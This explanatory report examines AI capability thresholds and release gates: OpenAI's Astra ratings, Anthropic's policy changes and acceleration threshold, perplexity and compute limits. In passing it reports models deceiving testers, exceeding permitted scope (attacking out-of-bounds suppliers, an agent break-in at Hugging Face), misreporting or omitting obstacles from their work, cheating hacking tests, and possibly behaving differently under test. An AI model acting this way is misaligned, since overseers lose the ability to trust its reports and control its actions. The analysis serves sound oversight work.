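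OpenAI can deploy a model rated High only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical rating requires such safeguards during development too. The advisory group assesses the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The gate therefore depends on both the capability rating and the safeguards, and the framework defines dangerous abilities much more specifically than it defines how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place.

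Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has critical capability levels for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company also uses alert thresholds as a safety margin. A model that reaches one may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Until February 2026, Anthropic matched AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to sets of required protections. It still uses some capability thresholds but now relies mainly on published arguments about risk. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features of such policies but stresses that each policy is different.

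The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets the developers who sign it define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Developers must also include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable.

| Policy | Levels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, in three areas | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
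| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | Stronger security and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Thresholds for weapons and automated AI research | A strong argument that the risk is acceptable |
| EU code | Tiers that each developer defines | Work may proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU and California rules. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle cross a threshold in one but not the other.

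Some researchers have instead adapted technology readiness levels to AI. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) proposed a scale with reviews that can send a project back to an earlier level. *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) pointed out that a technology's level depends on how broad a task it has to perform. A translation system may be proven for travel phrases but still experimental for court hearings. This makes it hard to assign a single readiness level to a general-purpose model.

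### Ratings given as a precaution

Developers have often assigned a danger level before anyone showed that the model had reached it:

| Model | Date | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | ASL-3 protections, for weapons | Tests could not rule out the need |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | High, biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Precaution |
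| Astra, before release (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026 | Possibly Critical, cybersecurity | Tests could not rule it out |
| Astra (OpenAI) | 1 September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Positive finding |

Test results can often fail either to prove that a model has reached a capability level or to rule it out. Suppose a developer sets a cutoff at a 50 per cent success rate on a set of dangerous tasks and runs 30 trials. By the usual 95 per cent standard, at least 21 successes would show that the model is above the cutoff, and nine or fewer would show that it is below. A model with 10 to 20 successes would get the lower rating if the developer requires proof that it has reached the level, but the higher rating if the developer requires proof that it has not. With 100 trials, this uncertain range narrows from about 33–67 per cent to 40–60 per cent.

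The cautious rule also removes the incentive to skip testing. If the developer has to rule a level out, an untested model keeps the higher rating, and the developer must run more trials to get the lower one. OpenAI's framework doesn't make the cautious rule mandatory, though. If the automated scores stay below their cutoffs, the advisory group can conclude that the model hasn't reached the level.

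Statistical error is only part of the uncertainty, because the tests measure the real danger indirectly. Correct answers to every question about growing a virus don't show whether a novice could grow one with the model's help. gentic.news argues that such gaps bias developers towards deciding that a threshold has not been crossed, and suggests intermediate warning levels. It also notes that Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model to have crossed the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and took protective measures for both.

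A cautious rating achieves little if the safeguards don't run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap began the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, but during that time the company's documents described a protection that some of its traffic didn't have.

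### Astra becomes Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification.

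OpenAI published the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

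These examples don't quite match the threshold, which refers to "many" well-defended systems and flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not many, but it chose the more cautious reading, even though the higher rating brought expense and delay.

The consequences are harder to judge. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but no update appeared. In August it held back its largest training run while continuing smaller ones under tighter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Four days later it announced the Critical rating and its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

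OpenAI may have kept to its rule, because Astra was only possibly Critical in August and the company had tightened its requirements by September. But the sequence shows a weakness in the gate. The framework sets no deadline for deciding on a level, so a developer can avoid formally triggering the halt by leaving a rating provisional until its safeguards are ready. Preparing safeguards early is sensible, and OpenAI's framework calls for it. If the halt applied as soon as the developer could no longer rule out a level, the developer would gain nothing by deciding late.

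OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the main restriction, which kept the model's most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary users and gave them first to a small group of testers.

The published evidence on safeguards included Astra's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker making ten independent attempts against Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, the test set may be harder than typical misuse, and OpenAI has other filters and monitors behind the refusals. But OpenAI didn't publish its cutoff for sufficient safeguards, so an outsider can't tell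 how narrowly Astra passed.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also warned Astra's users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Nothing above Critical

Astra's rating, Critical, is the highest on the scale. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to vetted customers and gave it the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 previously unknown flaws. A later model several times as capable would still be rated Critical.

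This is the range compression that Cox described in risk matrices, except that the top category has no upper limit. A Critical rating can still trigger the strongest safeguards, but officials can't use it to tell when those safeguards, designed for Astra, have become too weak for its successors. The EU code guards against this by requiring at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

### A model stopped without a level

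The clearest case of OpenAI holding back a finished model had no apparent connection with capability levels. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks or misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

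Neither her explanation nor the press reports mention a capability level. A level couldn't explain the decision anyway, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the highest cyber rating. The obstacle was the model's conduct, which the levels don't measure.

OpenAI hasn't published the cutoff that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. This became awkward in November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, a developer's published account of its tests, stated that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, in a passage quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This sounds similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It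 may well have been milder, but nobody outside the company can check without the scores and the cutoff.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The framework requires only security controls for that rating, so the rating was not grounds for withholding the model.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge

Anthropic had promised not to train or release models that were too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic would now hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the fixed safety levels with a revisable plan for future safeguards and a risk report every three to six months.

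*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the new policy contains no gate before deployment. Senior executives and the board have to approve large advances in capability, but the test is whether Anthropic has made a strong argument, which Anthropic itself judges. The policy also no longer covers cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promises to stop, which people had relied on when making decisions. Under the previous version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. thezvi considered the new condition a much larger exception because Anthropic could now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. The change also made future promises by any developer less credible.

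Anthropic replied that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside the company, considered the strict commitments a mistake from the start and preferred public goals. Some critics partly agreed. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for making the promise.

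Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but the company could just as well have made it in 2023, when it made its first commitments. A pledge to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would seriously disadvantage the developer, which is also when the developer has most reason to revise the pledge. Nobody outside Anthropic could prevent the revision. NASA's managers at least had to sign a waiver for each flight, whereas Anthropic removed the constraint for all future models at once. It did so openly, which gave customers, employees and lawmakers a chance to respond before any particular release depended on the change.

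### Back to levels in words

Anthropic still uses levels, although it has dropped its safety levels. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains revised thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. The research threshold involves a twofold acceleration of progress. The report gives its conclusions as verbal grades. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents with Anthropic's models. Two of the report's four grades moved up and neither rose above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

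Readers can interpret words such as "unlikely" differently, as Budescu's volunteers did with the climate reports, and Anthropic also has to combine several of these words into one judgment. It argues that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" because experience with earlier models and direct tests each make it unlikely, while the training methods and the results of deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour each make it somewhat unlikely.

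Suppose "unlikely" means 15 per cent, "somewhat unlikely" means 30 per cent, and a reader starts with even odds. The four arguments together lower the chance to about 0.6 per cent if they rest on independent evidence, but perhaps only to 15 per cent if they all rest on the same evidence. A reader who knows only the final grade can't tell how much overlap Anthropic assumed.

Outside reviewers can examine the reasoning behind a grade. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and agreed that the risk was very low. But it called the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Much of this additional evidence appeared only after the release,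 so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

By August, Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research because its best tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold but can't rule out that it has also passed a higher one.

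### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the company's scale of capability levels to High and Critical and removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. After the change, no result on persuasion could trigger a level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse.

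On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) linked the decision to Astra's possible Critical rating and to a test in July during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The new framework does not seem to have appeared by the start of December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and said that a framework to codify them was still in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra still used the High and Critical capability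 levels. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a continuous measure of how well a model predicts text.

The additional reviews address a gap in release gates, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in because the agents were still in testing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, it had underestimated what the model responsible could do and so wasn't monitoring it. Boeing made a similar mistake when it gave MCAS a low hazard rating, which exempted the system from the analysis most likely to show that the rating was wrong.

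### Control over the result

A developer can influence a danger rating without falsifying any test, because it also writes the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. It also pointed out that a model must automate attacks to reach the threshold, but could be dangerous well before then if it greatly helped human hackers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, made a related complaint about Anthropic's new threshold for novel biological weapons, which covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help.

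The developer's choice of tests matters too. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got the opposite ranking from a different test. It gave the models simulated hacking assignments and checked whether they attacked software suppliers outside the permitted targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Astra sometimes went ahead with an action after reasoning that it was out of bounds.

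Both results may be correct. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect explicit restrictions, and the institute ran its tests without the standard safeguards and in a simulation that the model may have recognised. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, which limits what any of these results can show. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have thought Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its authority. An official at a gate should therefore ask for at least one test that the developer didn't choose.

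The developer also controls how hard the testers try. OpenAI requires testers to use the strongest settings, but an outside reader can rarely verify their effort from the published score.

### Adding up jailbreak grades

Developers are also creating new ordinal scales for the safeguards. OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. A draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives a jailbreak several grades, each from 0 to 3, and adds them up.

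The sum has the same defect as an average of readiness levels. Suppose one scale grades the harm a jailbreak makes possible and another grades how easy it is to use. A jailbreak with grades of 3 and 0 totals 3, so it ranks below one with grades of 2 and 2, which totals 4. Squaring the grades before adding them would reverse the ranking. A company that fixes jailbreaks in order of their totals could leave the most harmful one until last because it is hard to use, even though a determined attacker would use it anyway. A hybrid rule could avoid this by treating any jailbreak with the top harm grade as urgent, whatever its other grades.

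### The case for levels

Much of this criticism is possible only because the developers published their levels. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cybersecurity 16 months before applying it to Astra, so outsiders could compare the decision with a text that the company hadn't written for that decision. If OpenAI had promised only to weigh risks and benefits sensibly, critics could not have pointed to a missed update or a missing safeguard standard.

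Levels also spread easily. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic credits its policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and California and New York to put the idea of such frameworks into law. Lawmakers would probably have taken longer to agree on a formula for the probability of catastrophe.

The strongest argument for capability levels is that they let a developer act before it can estimate the risk. No one has a record of AI-assisted catastrophes to calculate a failure rate from, and an invented probability might deserve no more trust than NASA's 1 in 100,000. Engineers can look for a dangerous ability once it has been described. OpenAI could notice that Astra was finding unknown flaws in well-defended software without first estimating the chance that Astra would cause a disaster.

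It is harder to show that the levels changed what the developers did. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but it might have done so without any framework. The controls on Astra are better evidence. OpenAI already monitored the training and testing of its strongest models when they could use tools. On 7 August, once it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

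## Continuous measures proposed or used as gates for AI

AI developers have mostly described their capability thresholds in words, but Anthropic expressed one as a rate. The company worries that if AI does much of the research on new AI, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. It therefore set the threshold at double the usual pace of progress, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met the threshold.

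### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company comes to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", which a footnote defines as two years of baseline progress in one year.

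The new pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. It must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

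In the footnote's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply the effective scale by 9. Two normal years multiply it by 81, so doubling the rate means achieving an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the work can bring less than twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the original wording could refer to either kind of doubling.

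In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Neither figure is an estimate of how fast the models improve.

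### Estimates on either side of the cutoff

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had criticised the company's February report partly because it thought the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR published two further assessments on 5 November.

METR read the August report without redactions. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

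METR made the other assessment after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

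Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord drew a lower figure from the same scores. Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump lowers the factor to about 1.4. Defenders of METR's figure replied that the index scores were just the part of the evidence it could publish.

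| Source | Estimated factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators |
| METR's review of that report | 1.97 | Figures in the unredacted version |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Index scores without the newest internal models |
| METR's investigation | 1.9 | Index scores including unreleased models |
| Ord | 1.4 | Index scores, allowing for one large training run |

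METR did not publish the probability that the true factor exceeds 2, but its interval allows a rough calculation, which is not METR's own. Assume that the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor has a normal distribution, with a median of 1.9. The interval then implies a standard deviation of

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 = 0.159

The cutoff of 2 lies (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above the median, so the chance that the true factor exceeds it is about 37 per cent. This result is sensitive to the assumed curve, because METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. If the curve is centred on the middle of the interval, at 2.05, the chance is 56 per cent.

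Either way, the evidence can't settle the question. With this much uncertainty, an estimate would have to be at least about 2.6 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the factor exceeds 2, and at most about 1.5 to show that it doesn't. If Anthropic had treated the threshold as met until it could rule that out, even the estimate of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card would have counted as meeting it.

### What the factor leaves out

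The calculation does not account for the cause of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that is right, and if the contributions add up, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes supply 0.18. Without AI, progress would now be 1.18 times as fast as before October 2025. The actual pace is only 1.6 times that, well short of double the first of Anthropic's two baselines. Doubling that baseline would require a measured factor of about 2.7.

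The 80 per cent is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

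The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score from any developer began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so an earlier baseline might have produced a larger factor. But METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later acceleration could be Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

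The measured change in growth also depends on where analysts split the data. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in the spring, its index grew 1.86 times as fast after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 as before it. Splitting the data one model later raised that ratio to 4.28.

A less obvious problem is that a ratio of growth rates depends on the spacing of the scale. Suppose a developer's best model scores 100, then 115 a year later and 144 the year after. Progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 (29 points against 15). Taking the logarithm of every score or squaring it keeps the models in the same order, but the logarithm reduces the factor to 1.6 and squaring raises it to 2.3. The spacing of Epoch's index comes from a statistical model that relates each AI model's ability to the difficulty of the benchmarks, so it isn't arbitrary. But a cutoff at 2 depends on that spacing more than a ranking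 of models would.

The index also covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR doesn't know whether messier work has sped up as much.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus is the clearest record of how its view changed. On 2 November the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, according to Zinner, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

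The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects. This is useful because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The declaration is also not clearly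 an admission against Anthropic's interests. A company can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk from investors, but rapid progress may also attract them.

The doubling threshold works more like an alarm than a release gate, because meeting it does not stop development or release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include research into security against the best-equipped attackers, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic recommends much stricter conditions for the industry, such as a strong argument that not even a state-backed group could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet them on its own. After the threshold was met, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

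### OpenAI's perplexity limits

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of data. The model reads text that was kept out of its training and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

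log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the actual next token)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower log-perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a log-perplexity of (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.20 + 1.61) / 4, or 0.90.

Pachocki published approximate values for several of OpenAI's models and described what those models could do. The middle column of the table converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

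| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | More new abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to go beyond a certain limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply to development, before any decision about release. He has not proposed a number for it. He guesses that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not present that range as a safe stopping point.

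He acknowledged four weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increased what models could do. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

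The size of an improvement is hard to judge when the floor is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed 21 per cent of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent. If the floor is 0.30, the two steps are nearly the same size, at 12 and 13 per cent. An agreement that set limits at equal intervals of log-perplexity could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

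### Objections to perplexity

For a gate, the most serious of these weaknesses is that the measure leaves out later training. thezvi noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's value would have let almost all of that progress through.

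Such a limit would also encourage developers to work more on whatever it doesn't count, as Japan's fuel-economy rules encouraged heavier cars. Without falsifying anything, a developer near the limit could stop pretraining and use the computing power for reasoning instead.

Log-perplexity is difficult to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 240. If one divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second 0.96, which is close to that of GPT-3.5. Measuring the error per byte removes this difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested it for future comparisons.

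Microsoft has published a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model and described it as similar to the value for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. OpenAI measured the values on its own internal code, so most outsiders can't repeat the test. Ord was also concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

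Even some people who doubt that perplexity is the right measure welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural basis for limits and urged other companies to publish their figures. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements after its share sale were due to end.

### Sudden abilities and smooth scores

Pachocki stressed that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. This adds to an older dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities appear this suddenly, the previous model might give a developer no warning.

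Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 per cent of the apparent cases in a large collection of tasks involved one of two measures that give no credit for a partly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became steady improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing an all-or-nothing measure.

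The mathematics is simple. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a tester records only whether whole answers are correct, the score stays near zero until the model gets about 70 per cent of the tokens right, then rises rapidly. Scoring each token would show the improvement much earlier. Testers lose the same kind of information when they record only whether a lander passed its speed limit.

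However, the jump is sometimes real. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so the right-hand column reflects the risk to the victim. An official should look at the separate steps for early warning and at complete attacks to judge the present danger.

The perplexity record partly supports both sides. Perplexity changed gradually as new abilities appeared, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but people who could see it still failed to predict the abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in smaller models. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the prediction error fell below a particular value, even when the researchers scored it on a continuous measure. A continuous score therefore gives useful warning only if someone has worked out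 how it relates to the danger, and OpenAI's few examples, which Pachocki matched to abilities after the fact, are not enough to establish that relationship.

### Computing power and time horizons

Lawmakers have preferred to measure the amount of computation used in training, which developers can calculate before training begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier AI uses a cutoff of 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties such as reporting serious incidents, but does not in itself block a release.

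A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the European cutoff. With 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above the cutoff.

The cutoff becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, then two years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer can match its ability with about 1.1 × 10²⁴. METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed it. Compute works better as an easy first filter for choosing which models to test more closely.

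METR's time horizon is closer to a mission-based score. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, based on the time a skilled person would need. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems designed for eight hours of work. METR then fitted a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths.

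A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If success follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve through those two points, the horizon is about two minutes at 95 per cent and seven seconds at 99 per cent.

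The right success rate to use depends on the gate's purpose. A company that wants to leave a model in charge of its accounts needs a high one. An attacker who can try again after every failure may be satisfied with 50 per cent or much less, so a test for danger should use a low success rate.

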